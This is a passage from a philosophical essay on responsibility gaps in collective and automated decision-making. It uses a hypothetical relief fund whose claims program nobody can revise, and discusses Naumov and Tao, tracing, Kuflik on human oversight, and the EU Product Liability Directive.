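"She could not have prevented it" is a vague excuse when several people are involved, because each may have been able to prevent the outcome only with the others' help. Naumov and Tao (2025) give it a precise meaning in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. A person has *counterfactual responsibility* for an outcome if, at some point in the process, she had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A decision-making arrangement is *gap-free* if, however the process ends, at least one person is responsible in this sense.

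Their main example is the procedure for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Only the President can authorise a launch. Two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that nobody can turn both. The process can end in three ways:

| What happens | Who could have guaranteed the opposite? |
|---|---|
| The President does not authorise a launch, and no missile flies | No one |
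| The President authorises it, at least one officer does not turn the key, and no missile flies | No one |
| The President authorises it, both officers turn their keys, and the missiles fly | The President and each officer |

If the missiles are launched, the President and both officers are responsible, because any of them could have stopped the launch alone. If the missiles are not launched, no one is responsible, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch. The President could not, since an officer might have refused. Suppose officer A turns her key and officer B does not. B's refusal prevented the launch, but turning his key would have caused one only if A also turned hers, which B could not ensure. If the country was under attack and needed to strike back, no one could be held responsible for the failure to do so.

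Naumov and Tao prove that an arrangement is gap-free if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that whatever course the process takes, it reaches a point at which one person can guarantee either outcome. They assume that there are only two possible outcomes, yes and no, that everyone knows what happened at earlier steps, and that only individuals, not groups, can be responsible.

Anyone who could have guaranteed either outcome is responsible for the one that happened, because she could have guaranteed the other. This is the first half of the proof. The second half relies on the fact that two people can't both have the power to guarantee opposite outcomes at the same moment, because if both used it the decision would have to be yes and no at once. Suppose that, at the first moment when anyone can guarantee an outcome, the person who can do so can guarantee "no" but not "yes".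 Then nobody else can guarantee "yes" at that moment either. She can keep the process heading for "no", and it can get there without anyone ever gaining the power to guarantee "yes". The process would then end in a "no" that no individual could have prevented, which is a gap. So in a gap-free arrangement, the first person who can guarantee anything must be able to guarantee both outcomes.

The result does not extend to every case. With a third possible outcome, such as "maybe", one person may be able to prevent each outcome without being able to bring any of them about, so the arrangement is gap-free without a dictator. When people lack information, it seems unfair to hold them responsible for not using a strategy they could not have known would work. For example, someone who draws the short straw could have drawn the other one, but could not tell them apart. Naumov and Tao adjust the definition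 for such cases and find that the theorem no longer holds in its simple form.

The definition of responsibility is also open to dispute. Naumov and Tao take it from Frankfurt's 1969 article, but Frankfurt stated the principle to attack it with the case of Jones and Black. Naumov and Tao also mention another sense, in which people are responsible for whatever they made certain. In that sense, a President who refuses to authorise a launch is responsible for no missile being launched.

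Whether anyone is responsible for the relief fund's refusals depends on where the process begins. If it begins after the founders destroyed the key, nobody could have guaranteed payment to a family below the dam, so nobody is responsible for the refusals. (The households on the hill are responsible for their own undeserved payments, since each could have declined to make a claim.) If the process begins with the founders' decision to use the program, they could have prevented every refusal by not launching it. Treated as a single agent, the founders would resemble a dean in another of Naumov and Tao's examples, who may either decide a question herself or leave it to a majority vote of a three-member committee. The dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because she could have decided otherwise herself, and no committee member is responsible for anything. The definition therefore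 supports the view that no one is responsible only if the founders' choice is left out.

A divided case requires no such choice of starting point. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe the many US states in which a prisoner on death row can be spared only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later shows the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have saved him alone, so neither is responsible in the counterfactual sense. Letting the board decide first does not solve this, because a board that refuses can say the governor might have refused anyway, and the governor can say the board had already settled the matter.

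The five trustees who each hold a piece of the key are in the same position. Each can block a repair but can't guarantee one. If they hand over their pieces one at a time and the first trustee refuses, no one is counterfactually responsible for the program's next refusal. If four have handed theirs over and the fifth knows it, she alone is responsible for the program not being repaired. Taking turns in public therefore helps establish responsibility only when nearly all the trustees have already handed over their pieces.

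Jiang and Naumov also show that arrangements without a dictator can avoid gaps if only bad outcomes require someone to be responsible. For example, two factories on a river can each decide whether to pollute it, and the fish die only if both do. If the fish die, both factories are responsible, because each could have saved them. Giving several people a veto over a harmful action works the same way. A veto doesn't help the relief fund's flooded families, because they are harmed by a failure to act.

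### Four kinds of gap

Even if nobody could have prevented a refusal, other kinds of responsibility may remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the debate has treated four problems as one. They also point out that bureaucracies and companies can produce responsibility gaps without machine learning, because so many people contribute to a decision that none of them can fairly be blamed for it. This is known as the problem of many hands.

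*Culpability*, or blameworthiness, is the kind of responsibility that mainly concerned Matthias and Sparrow. In the relief fund, no one is culpable for any refusal considered by itself, because the director knows about the refusals but has no control over them, and the founders had control but did not know about the dam. Whether the founders were wrong to destroy the key is a separate question, and if they were, they are to blame for doing so.

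*Moral accountability* is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of a gap in it is a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis because an opaque system produced it. The valley has hardly any such gap. The founders can say why they chose one gauge and why they destroyed the key. Anyone can use the program's public, unchanging code to explain why it refused a particular claim, which is easier than explaining the decisions of most human officials.

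*Public accountability* is the duty of public officials to explain and justify their conduct to a body that can question and judge them, and perhaps impose consequences. Suppose a county government had set up the fund instead of a charity. The county council could summon the officials, hear an exact account of every refusal, condemn the rule, and dismiss whoever had recommended it. But accountability is also supposed to improve an institution, because officials who have to explain their failures learn from them. These officials might learn a great deal, but the fund would be no better for it because no one could revise the rule, so public accountability would close only half of the gap.

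*Active responsibility* is the duty to promote certain goals and prevent future harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that gaps in active responsibility arise when people don't realise they have this duty, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. They mention soldiers who know the law of war but have had too little training with a new weapon, or can't resist pressure from their superiors. Better training and institutions can help in such cases. In the valley, everyone knows what needs to be done and most people would gladly do it, but no one can revise the program. If people can't have a duty to do the impossible, no one there has a duty to make the program pay the right families next time.

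This is the hardest of the four gaps to fill. Someone who once had power over the system can take the blame for past harm and explain it, but preventing the next harm requires someone who has power now. The director still has some duties, such as warning households not to count on the fund, raising money for a second one, and asking the county to clear the channel so that the gauge reads accurately. These would reduce the damage, but none would give a flooded family access to the ten million dollars.

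### Replies from the sceptics

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but doubt that they matter much. Peter Königs asked in 2022 when they occur and why anyone should be concerned about them. Simpson and Müller, in an argument discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, compare autonomous machines to bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts that nobody is to blame if engineers made the risk as low as they could. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that such gaps are sometimes welcome.

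The comparison with bridges suits the first dam failure, which was an accident as far as the fund was concerned, but not the second. People accept accidents partly because they expect somebody to do something about them afterwards. Once a bridge has collapsed, it harms nobody else, and engineers use what they learn from it to strengthen the next one. The relief fund continues unchanged after its failures, and everyone can predict the next refusals.

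Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace this disagreement to an older one. Some philosophers, including Sparrow, think that others can rightly hold a person responsible only if she already is responsible, which requires capacities such as control. Others follow Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that our practices of resenting, blaming and forgiving one another determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon place Tigard in the second group. He thinks these practices are varied and flexible, so people can adapt them to new machines, and that someone who can't be blamed may still owe an answer.

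Flexible practices still need a suitable person to apply to. Oimann and Tollon explain that, for philosophers in Strawson's tradition, a majority's anger can't make someone responsible unless the anger is also fitting. Everyone in the valley may resent the director, but resentment hardly fits a person who took the job after the key was gone and has done what she can. Tigard could fairly reply that the founders, not the technology, created this problem when they destroyed the key. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, similarly argues that the supposed gap for AI is either the problem of many hands or the question of whether groups can be responsible. That description fits the five trustees well, but once the key was destroyed, no individual or group could act, so neither problem describes what is wrong now.

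Another reply, which Oimann and Tollon attribute to Johannes Himmelreich, is that control over a risk can be enough for responsibility. A commander may have no control over the particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes, but she controls the risk of it because she decides whether to send the weapon. This is a good answer to Sparrow. In the relief fund case, the reply applies to the founders, who took the risk, but not to anyone in the charity today.

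The most ambitious reply is that too many people are responsible. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a person must answer for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss it as misfortune. He owes the child's parents an account of what happened, an acknowledgement of his part in it, and an assurance that he took care and takes such things seriously. Kiener distinguishes this from strict liability in law, because it obliges the driver only to answer for the harm, not to accept punishment or pay damages.

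When a self-driving lorry hits someone, many people may meet both conditions, including the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, and the users who relied on it. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility and thinks the real difficulty is how to deal with it in practice.

The relief fund also has plenty of people to hold responsible, at least at first. The founders chose the rule and the contractor wrote the code, and both had a duty to guard against refusing the families the fund was meant to help. They owe those families an answer, so "no one is responsible" is false if it means that nobody has to answer for the refusals. The director, who caused none of the refusals, owes no answer of this kind.

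But the founders' answer would be worse than the lorry driver's. He can promise to keep driving carefully, or to stop driving. The founders can apologise for a refusal, but they can't promise that it won't happen again, and they would have to repeat the apology after every flood. The contractor may also close, and the founders will eventually die, while the program goes on deciding claims for as long as the network runs and the money lasts. Wrongful refusals will make the money last longer. In sixty years, the program could still be turning away flooded families after everyone who has to answer for it has died.

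## Those who gave up the power are responsible

The people who run the relief fund today can't make its program pay the right families, but they could if the founders had kept the key. The founders had full control in the week of the launch and chose to give it up by destroying the key. Many people would say this makes the founders responsible for the program's refusals, even though no one can correct them now. Anyone who defends that view has to explain what was wrong with destroying the key and how that choice can make the founders responsible for refusals years later.

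### Kuflik on what a delegator must keep

Kuflik accepted relying on computers, since nobody is the best judge of everything and a sensible person leaves some matters to those who know more. But he concluded that people must keep oversight of the computers they rely on, and he objected to handing over authority that nobody can take back. Any delegate can fail, including one that usually does better than the people it replaced. Since people are fallible too, Kuflik thought it hard to see how they could ever have enough reason to believe they had built a decision-maker that never fails.

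One of his examples is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American warning system reported with 99.9% certainty that the country was under massive Soviet missile attack. Its radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had thought of when specifying how the system should respond. The founders of the relief fund made the same kind of mistake when they forgot the tributary.

Kuflik then asked which powers people should keep, and treated case-by-case override differently from periodic review. Suppose an autopilot flies passenger jets more safely than pilots do. A pilot who overrides it because he is bored, or thinks he can save 5% of the fuel, may well make things worse. But he should obviously take over if the plane is heading into a mountain. A computer can be more reliable overall and still be less reliable in a few situations that people easily recognise. Kuflik therefore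 favoured an override limited to such emergencies, perhaps one that two crew members must activate together.

Kuflik accepted that in rare cases it might be better to have no override at all. Moor had described a possible case twenty years earlier, in an article that appears beside Kuflik's in Weckert's anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007). If computers drove cars much more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them, there would be a strong argument for making an override impossible.

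Kuflik thought that no responsible person could give up periodic review, in which people check the computer's record and can take the job away from it, even where an override would do more harm than good. To hand over a job responsibly, people must be able to judge whether the computer can do it. If they could judge that before the handover, they can also judge it afterwards, and they should be ready to act on what they find. Similarly, a patient whose doctor turned up drunk would stop taking the doctor's prescriptions, even if the doctor had come well recommended. Kuflik had used the same argument against submitting permanently to another human being, so it does not rest on a special distrust of machines.

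On this account, the founders may have been right to give up the override, because the mayor could have pressed the staff to reverse refusals that should have stood. But they should have kept the power to revise the program after reviewing its record. Kuflik also considered a system whose makers had left no possibility of human intervention, and held them morally responsible for that arrangement. They deserve credit if the system proves more reliable than a comparable one with an override, and criticism if it proves less reliable.

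The founders can reply that they destroyed the key because the people holding it might fail too, and Kuflik's argument does not show that a future director would have used it well. But he also recommended checks and balances for experts, and the founders could have applied that advice to keyholders. If they had given pieces of the key to five trustees and let any three approve a change, no single person could have stolen the money or blocked a repair. Their fear of a bad director was a good reason to divide the key, but to justify destroying it, they would have to show that every way of sharing it was more dangerous than having no key.

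### Tracing a harm to an earlier choice

Even if the founders were wrong to destroy the key, it doesn't follow that they are responsible for three hundred refusals two years later, when they no longer had any control. The usual argument that they are responsible relies on *tracing*, on which people are responsible for a harm because of an earlier choice that removed their power to prevent it.

Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian. By then his reflexes are too impaired for him to avoid it. He is still responsible, because he had control when he got drunk, and he knew or should have known that it might lead to this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this derivative responsibility. Someone is directly responsible if she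 meets all the conditions for responsibility when she acts, and derivatively responsible if she fails one of them then but met it at some suitable earlier time.

The earlier choice has to meet the knowledge condition as well as the control condition. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, compares the drunk driver with one whose judgement is impaired by an unknown side effect of a new medicine. The second driver took the pill freely but is not to blame for driving badly, because he could not have known about the side effect.

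The founders clearly meet the control condition, since nobody forced them to destroy the key. It is less clear whether they meet the knowledge condition, because nobody in the valley was thinking about the dam in the week of the launch.

### Whether the harm was foreseeable

Vargas (2005) argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* that people often seem derivatively responsible for things they could not have foreseen at any earlier time when they had control. His best-known case is Jeff, a middle manager who lays off a group of long-serving employees rudely and insensitively. Jeff is by now so thoroughly a jerk that, as Vargas sees it, he can't help behaving like one. He became a jerk on purpose at 15, because he thought it would make him popular with girls. He could not have foreseen at that age how he would treat employees in middle age, yet he seems responsible for how he treats them. Vargas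 concluded that philosophers must give up tracing, rethink how much a person needs to have known, or accept that people are responsible less often than they had thought.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it depends on how one describes the outcome. They give three descriptions of what Jeff does, and the relief fund's refusals allow three similar ones:

| Description | Jeff | The relief fund |
|---|---|---|
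| Exact | He fires these employees on this day in this manner | The program refuses three hundred families after this dam fails |
| Broader | He fires some employees in a despicable way | The program refuses families whose flood does not reach the gauge |
| Broadest | He treats some people badly because of his character | The program decides some claims wrongly, and no one can correct it |

They argue that Jeff only had to foresee the broadest outcome, and that even a boy of 15 could foresee that. Someone who chooses to get drunk doesn't know exactly what he will do later either. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe (2011) also defends tracing and argues that a closer look at the knowledge condition makes Vargas's problem much less serious.

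The reply applies even more strongly to the founders than to Jeff. People keep the power to revise a system largely because they can't foresee everything that will go wrong with it. If the founders could have foreseen every flood, they could have written a rule for each and would hardly have needed a key. "We could not have known about the dam" is therefore a poor excuse for destroying the key.

But a description as broad as the one in the last row of the table can make people responsible for too much. Engineers who build a motorway know that people will die on it, and most of them do nothing wrong. Foresight makes someone blameworthy only if they should not have taken the risk. Dan had no good reason to get drunk before driving home, whereas the founders wanted to protect ten million dollars from theft and political pressure. If that reason was good enough, the refusals resulted from a reasonable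 risk that turned out badly. But if dividing the key would have given the same protection, the founders were careless with other families' money.

Some philosophers think this judgement about the earlier choice is enough. Flummer (2016), in *In Defense of Tracing*, reports Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are responsible, without tracing. Andrew Khoury, whose view Shabo describes, goes further and holds that a person is equally blameworthy whether or not the bad consequence occurs.

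The choice between these views makes little practical difference for Dan, who has one accident. It matters more for people who set up a system that runs for decades. If the founders are responsible for each refusal, their responsibility grows with every flood, although they have done nothing since the launch. If they are only responsible for having been reckless with the key, their blame was fixed by the end of that week and would be the same if the dam had held. The second view seems fairer to the founders, since they don't control the floods, but it has more trouble explaining why they owe something to the particular families whose claims the program refused.

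### Responsibility for the fact that no one is responsible

Tracing depends on what people could foresee. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, instead consider only what each person could have guaranteed. In their main example, 15 kilograms of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and two factories have 20 kilograms each. Factory A decides whether to dump its pollutant, and then Factory B decides, knowing what A did.

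If only B dumps, B is counterfactually responsible for the dead fish, because it could have saved them by holding back. If A dumps, the fish die and no one is counterfactually responsible. A could not have guaranteed that they would live, since B might have dumped anyway, and by the time B decides, it is too late to save them.

But by holding back, A could have guaranteed that either the fish would live or B would be responsible for killing them. A is therefore responsible for the gap, and Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility for the deaths. Their everyday example is a conference paper that never gets reviewed. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible for the missing review, but if the chair never assigned it to anyone, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible.

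*Higher-order responsibility* extends this idea as far as necessary. Let G₀ be the set of all harmful outcomes. Then, for each order d = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

- A person has responsibility of order d for an outcome in G<sub>d−1</sub> if, when her turn came, she had a choice that would have kept the outcome out of G<sub>d−1</sub> whatever the people after her did.
- G<sub>d</sub> contains the outcomes in G<sub>d−1</sub> for which no one has responsibility of order d.

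First-order responsibility is ordinary counterfactual responsibility, and G₁ is the ordinary responsibility gap. With a third factory, C, which also has 20 kilograms and decides last, second-order responsibility is no longer enough. If A dumps, no one could have guaranteed that the fish would live, and no one could have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for their deaths, because if A had held back, B might have dumped and left the same gap. But A could have guaranteed that someone would at least be responsible for the gap, so it has third-order responsibility.

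Jiang and Naumov prove that if n people each act once, in turn, knowing what the others have already done, then Gₙ is empty. That is, whenever harm occurs, at least one of them is responsible for it at order n or lower.

The proof starts with any sequence of choices that avoids the harm. Suppose everyone before the last person has followed that sequence. She can avoid the harm by following it too, so if harm occurs, she has first-order responsibility. Now suppose everyone before the last two people has followed it. If the second-to-last person also follows it, the last person will have first-order responsibility for any harm. So if harm occurs and no one has first-order responsibility for it, the second-to-last person left the sequence and has second-order responsibility. Each step back towards the start adds at most one order, and there are only n steps.

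The theorem holds only for harms that someone could have avoided, because its proof requires at least one safe sequence of actions. When every possible sequence ends in harm, no one is responsible at any order. The theorem therefore applies to the relief fund only if the sequence starts early enough to include the founders' choice.

Under the theorem, someone is responsible even in a divided case where no one had ordinary counterfactual responsibility. Suppose again that the five trustees take turns deciding whether to hand over their pieces of the key. If only the fifth refuses, he has first-order responsibility, as before. If the fourth refuses after three have agreed, he has second-order responsibility, because agreeing would have left the decision to the fifth. By the same reasoning, if the first refuses, he has fifth-order responsibility and no one else has any.

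One could also hold all five responsible as a group, since together they could have made the repair. Jiang and Naumov think group responsibility can lead to a "circle of blame", in which each member blames the next, and they prefer a method that picks out individuals. But their method may pick someone out by luck, because if all five trustees would have refused, the first bears all the responsibility only because she had to answer first. The theorem also doesn't measure how much blame fifth-order responsibility deserves.

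### A bill that closed a gap in Montana

Shi (2024), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, had already defined a series of higher-order gaps for processes in which the same person may act several times. She proved that the series ends, again only if the outcome was avoidable, but her limit is much higher than Jiang and Naumov's. For five people who each make one yes-or-no choice, it is 31 orders rather than five.

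Shi used the real case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murdering a 17-year-old girl. Thirty years later, amid doubts about the evidence, his lawyer petitioned for clemency. The Governor supported him, but could grant clemency only if a state board recommended it, and the board had made clear that it would not. In December 2014 the state's House of Representatives received a bill that would let the Governor decide regardless of the board's recommendation.

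If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused to recommend clemency, no one would have been counterfactually responsible for keeping Beach in prison, just as in the death-row example. But the legislature would have been responsible for this gap, because it could have passed the bill and made the Governor solely responsible for the decision. The board would have been responsible for the gap too, because it could have recommended clemency and let the Governor decide.

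The House approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November. The legislature could close the gap because it still had the power to change who decided. The relief fund's founders were in the same position before they destroyed the key.

### A designer who burns the key

We can also apply the factories' method to a key. Suppose a designer has written a claims program with a fault that everyone knows about. She either burns the key needed to repair the fault or leaves it with a keyholder. A church then decides whether to launch the program for the whole valley, and the county decides after the church. If the key still exists, the keyholder then decides whether to repair the fault. Families suffer if the church or the county launches the program and no one repairs it.

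| What happens | Who could have guaranteed that no family would suffer? |
|---|---|
| The designer keeps the key, the church launches, and the keyholder makes no repair | The keyholder |
| The designer keeps the key, only the county launches, and the keyholder makes no repair | The county and the keyholder |
| The designer burns the key, and only the county launches | The county |
| The designer burns the key, and the church launches | No one |

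In the last row, the designer can say that keeping the key might not have helped, because the keyholder might have done nothing. The church can say that the county might have launched the program anyway. The county can say that the harm was already certain when it decided, and the keyholder can say that they had no key. All four excuses are true, so no one is counterfactually responsible.

Yet the designer and the church could each have ensured that someone would be responsible for any harm. If the designer had left the key with the keyholder, the keyholder would have been responsible for failing to use it. If the church had held back, the county would have been responsible for launching the program. So the designer and the church both have second-order responsibility. The theorem allows for up to four orders when four people act, but two are enough here.

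This method adds most when one person burns the key and others launch the program, as happens when a developer publishes code that strangers put to use. The relief fund's founders did both, so they already have ordinary counterfactual responsibility if one counts from the launch. A developer who only burns the key can't prevent the harm alone. She removes the person whom families could have asked to put it right. (Courts have had to decide whether the law should hold such developers liable, most prominently over Tornado Cash.)

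This definition takes no account of people's reasons, so someone can be responsible without being to blame. A designer who burns the key to stop a thief is as responsible as one who burns it out of spite. A designer can also escape responsibility too easily, by leaving the key with someone who is able to make the repair but who she knows is too lazy to do it. The families would then have someone to blame, but they would be no better off. Kuflik's duty is more demanding because it requires people to be ready to use the power they keep.

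### Chance, ignorance and missing people

Neither Shi nor Jiang and Naumov include chance in their models, and adding it can leave harms for which no one is responsible at any order. Suppose the founders can afford one gauge and must choose between the main river and the tributary, and the next flood comes down the other one. They could have avoided the harm by choosing differently, but neither choice would have guaranteed that they avoided it. The theorem would still hold if the model counted the weather as one of the people, but this would make the weather responsible for the harm.

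The example of the burned key changes if there is even one chance in a million that the keyholder will die before she can make the repair. Leaving the key with her then no longer guarantees that someone will answer for the harm, so by the strict definition the designer is free of responsibility and the church alone is responsible for the gap. That can't be right, because burning the key raised the chance that no one will answer for the harm from one in a million to a near certainty once the church launches. A better definition would consider how much a choice changed that chance, though it would need a threshold for how large a change is enough.

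The definition also has problems when people lack information. If the church and the county had to decide at the same moment after the key was gone, neither could guarantee anything by holding back, because neither would know what the other would do. The same reasoning would then leave only the designer responsible for the gap. If the church decides first but doesn't know that the designer has burned the key, the definition still makes it responsible, although it had every reason to think that someone could repair the program. Shi left cases of missing information to future work.

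The theorem also shows only that a responsible person existed. That person may have since died or be impossible to identify. A blockchain records which address renounced ownership of a program, but it need not record whose address it was. Families could then know which act left them without a remedy but not whom to ask about it.

Sometimes people lose the power to revise a system without anyone choosing to give it up. When one of five trustees dies and nobody can find her piece of the key, her death is nobody's fault. But the founders could have designed the key so that any three pieces were enough, and deaths among five people over several decades are easy to foresee. Yam's developers did not intend to lock its users out either, so the question is whether they tested the code carefully enough before releasing it. Fischer and Tognazzini reason similarly about another of Vargas's cases, in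 which a mother on her first visit to Florida freezes in terror when an alligator attacks her small son. They doubt that she is responsible for failing to save him, but think that anyone who believes she is should trace her responsibility to her failure to learn about the local wildlife before the trip.

An earlier choice is harder to find when the power disappears slowly. Shabo points out that the reply to Vargas relies on Jeff having decided to become a jerk. Other people become insensitive over many years, with no single moment at which they should have seen where they were heading. A benefits office can lose control of its software in a similar way. Its programmers retire one by one, and each year the office puts off training replacements because the system still works. Shabo tentatively suggests that a person may be blameworthy for the cumulative effect of what she freely did over a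 long period, even if she could not have foreseen that effect at any particular time. That might cover a manager who ran the office for thirty years, but it is less helpful if ten managers ran it for three years each and each left the software only slightly harder to repair.

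## The view that responsibility can be assigned without control

Even if none of the benefits office's ten managers deserves blame for the state of its software, the people whose benefits it stops still need their money and want to know why it stopped. Some philosophers and lawyers conclude that people should not have to wait for either until someone who had control is found. They think a society can decide in advance who must answer for a system and who must pay for the harm it does, much as it decides who must insure a car.

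Assigning responsibility without control seems to conflict with the principle that responsibility should not exceed power. Most defenders of the view avoid the conflict by assigning something milder than blame, such as a duty to explain or financial liability.

### Nissenbaum on paying and answering

Nissenbaum argued in articles from 1994 and 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to the four causes she identified. One is the problem of many hands. The others are that developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer itself, and software companies claim the rights of ownership while their licence terms deny liability.

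Nissenbaum relied on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which holds that a person is to blame for a harm if her faulty action caused it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when software is involved, the person at fault is often not the person whose action caused the harm. The programmer made the mistake, but the user's action set off the harm, so neither clearly meets both conditions for blame.

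One of her remedies was strict liability, under which a victim must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. She recommended it for defective consumer software and for software "whose impact on society and individuals is great". She also advised people to "keep accountability distinct from liability to compensate". After a malfunction, she argued, they should presume that someone is accountable unless a careful inquiry finds that no one was at fault.

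An insurer might pay the flooded families in the valley within a week. Following Nissenbaum's advice, an inquiry would still question the founders. It would also require the contractor to say whether anyone had tested the rule against a map of the river, even if the contractor paid no compensation.

Cooper and colleagues defend strict liability by arguing that without it, victims bear the cost of "bad luck". Strict liability moves that cost to those best placed to prevent the harm and gives them a reason to take extraordinary care. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, discuss a similar idea from economics, that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. They point out that the user of an AI agent may be a bad choice, because she may not notice a defect and may be unable to change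 the agent even if she does.

Everyone in the valley is now in that user's position. No one can prevent the program's next wrongful refusal, however much they spend, so the economic argument gives no reason to hold anyone liable unless it is applied to the week of the launch, when the founders could have kept the key at little cost. The usual case for strict liability therefore still depends on someone having had control at some time, although the victim does not have to prove that that person used it badly.

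Nissenbaum's account of accountability goes further. As *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) explains it, a person is accountable for whatever she is responsible for, but she can also be accountable for things she isn't responsible for, such as what her subordinate, her pet or her machine did. These examples fit the relief fund only partly, since an employer can dismiss a subordinate and an owner can put a dog on a lead, but nobody can now control the fund that the founders set up.

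Lechterman also describes a proposal by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders to hold artificial agents themselves accountable, though not responsible, because people can sanction them by modifying or deleting them. Even this proposal would not work for the relief fund's program, which no one can modify or delete.

### Taking responsibility

Some philosophers think people can become responsible by accepting responsibility. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, compares several versions of this idea. Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for everything an army's autonomous weapons do, even if nothing else connected her to a particular death. Her agreement would make her liable to blame and punishment.

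Kiener rejected that proposal in a 2022 article and defended a milder one. He compared taking responsibility to giving consent. A patient makes an operation permissible by agreeing to it. Similarly, someone involved in developing or using an AI system can make herself answerable for its harms by saying, before or after they occur, that she will answer for them. She then has to explain what happened, apologise, find out how the victims are, and take precautions against similar harm.

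Goetze argued in the same year that computer professionals have a duty to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for what those systems do. This duty leaves them less choice than Kiener's proposal, under which a developer who never offers to answer for a system may never become answerable in this way.

Suppose the current director tells the flooded families that she will answer for the fund. She didn't design it, but she runs the charity it belongs to, so she may be close enough to it for Kiener's purposes. She can publish the list of refusals, visit the families and apologise on the charity's behalf. This would mean a good deal to people who have so far dealt only with a program. But she can't change the rule, which is the most important precaution.

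Gogoshin doubts that taking responsibility helps people who lack control. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people who take responsibility even for accidents gain control and have fewer of them. Drawing on Bruce Waller's work, Gogoshin replies that blaming someone for what she can't control "does not magically impart that control" and often makes her helpless and apathetic. Dennett's advice suits a clumsy driver, who can practise, but the director could study the program for years and still be unable to change it.

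Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, assigns responsibility whether or not anyone accepts it. He considers harm that results from many actions, none of them wrong in itself, and proposes that everyone whose action contributed should bear full responsibility, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to excuse them. His models include strict liability and backpropagation, the method by which a neural network learns. After the network makes an error, backpropagation works backwards from the output and adjusts each connection according to its contribution, so that the next output is better.

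In a strict case, by comparison, people could trace a wrongful refusal back through the program to the contractor and the founders, but they could not make the adjustment that such tracing is meant to allow.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive applies to products that reach the market or go into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

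A manufacturer doesn't need to have any control over a product when it causes harm to be liable for a defect that was there from the start. Control matters for defects that appear later. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or if it is able to supply software updates, whether or not it ever does. Three other provisions depend on this definition:

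- Under Article 7(2)(e), a court that assesses a product's safety considers the time when it went on the market or, if the manufacturer kept control after that, the time when that control ended.
- Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market.
- Article 11(2) removes that defence if the defect results from software, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, and the matter was within the manufacturer's control.

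Suppose two companies sell automatic pumps that keep cellars dry. The first can update its pumps' program over the internet. The second has fixed its program in a chip that no one can alter. If both programs fail to start the pump when water rises slowly, both companies are liable for the flooded cellars, even though the second could not have corrected its program after the sale.

Suppose instead that both pumps were safe when sold, but three years later criminals invent an attack that switches them off. The first company is liable if it fails to supply the update that would have stopped the attack. The second can argue that its control ended with the sale and that its pump was as safe as anyone could have expected at the time. The directive may therefore reward a manufacturer for giving up the power to revise its product.

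The second company's customers can best answer that an internet-connected pump was defective from the start if no one could ever update it, which makes the loss of control itself the defect. This argument is promising because buyers of connected devices may well be entitled to expect security updates, but the courts must decide whether they are.

If the second company later sells a pump that can receive updates, that alone would not prove the old pump defective. The draft text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* already contained this rule, which protects companies that improve their products. The rule would also matter to a company that could correct a fixed program only by publishing a new one, as Liquity's team did.

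The directive would do little for the valley. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but a family whose claim the program refuses has suffered a purely financial loss. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and the charity's program might fall under that exclusion.

The right to compensation is also limited in time. It generally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period, but no one can modify a product of this kind, so the period never restarts. A program that runs for sixty years could do harm for the last fifty without anyone being liable under the directive.

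### California's bar on blaming the machine

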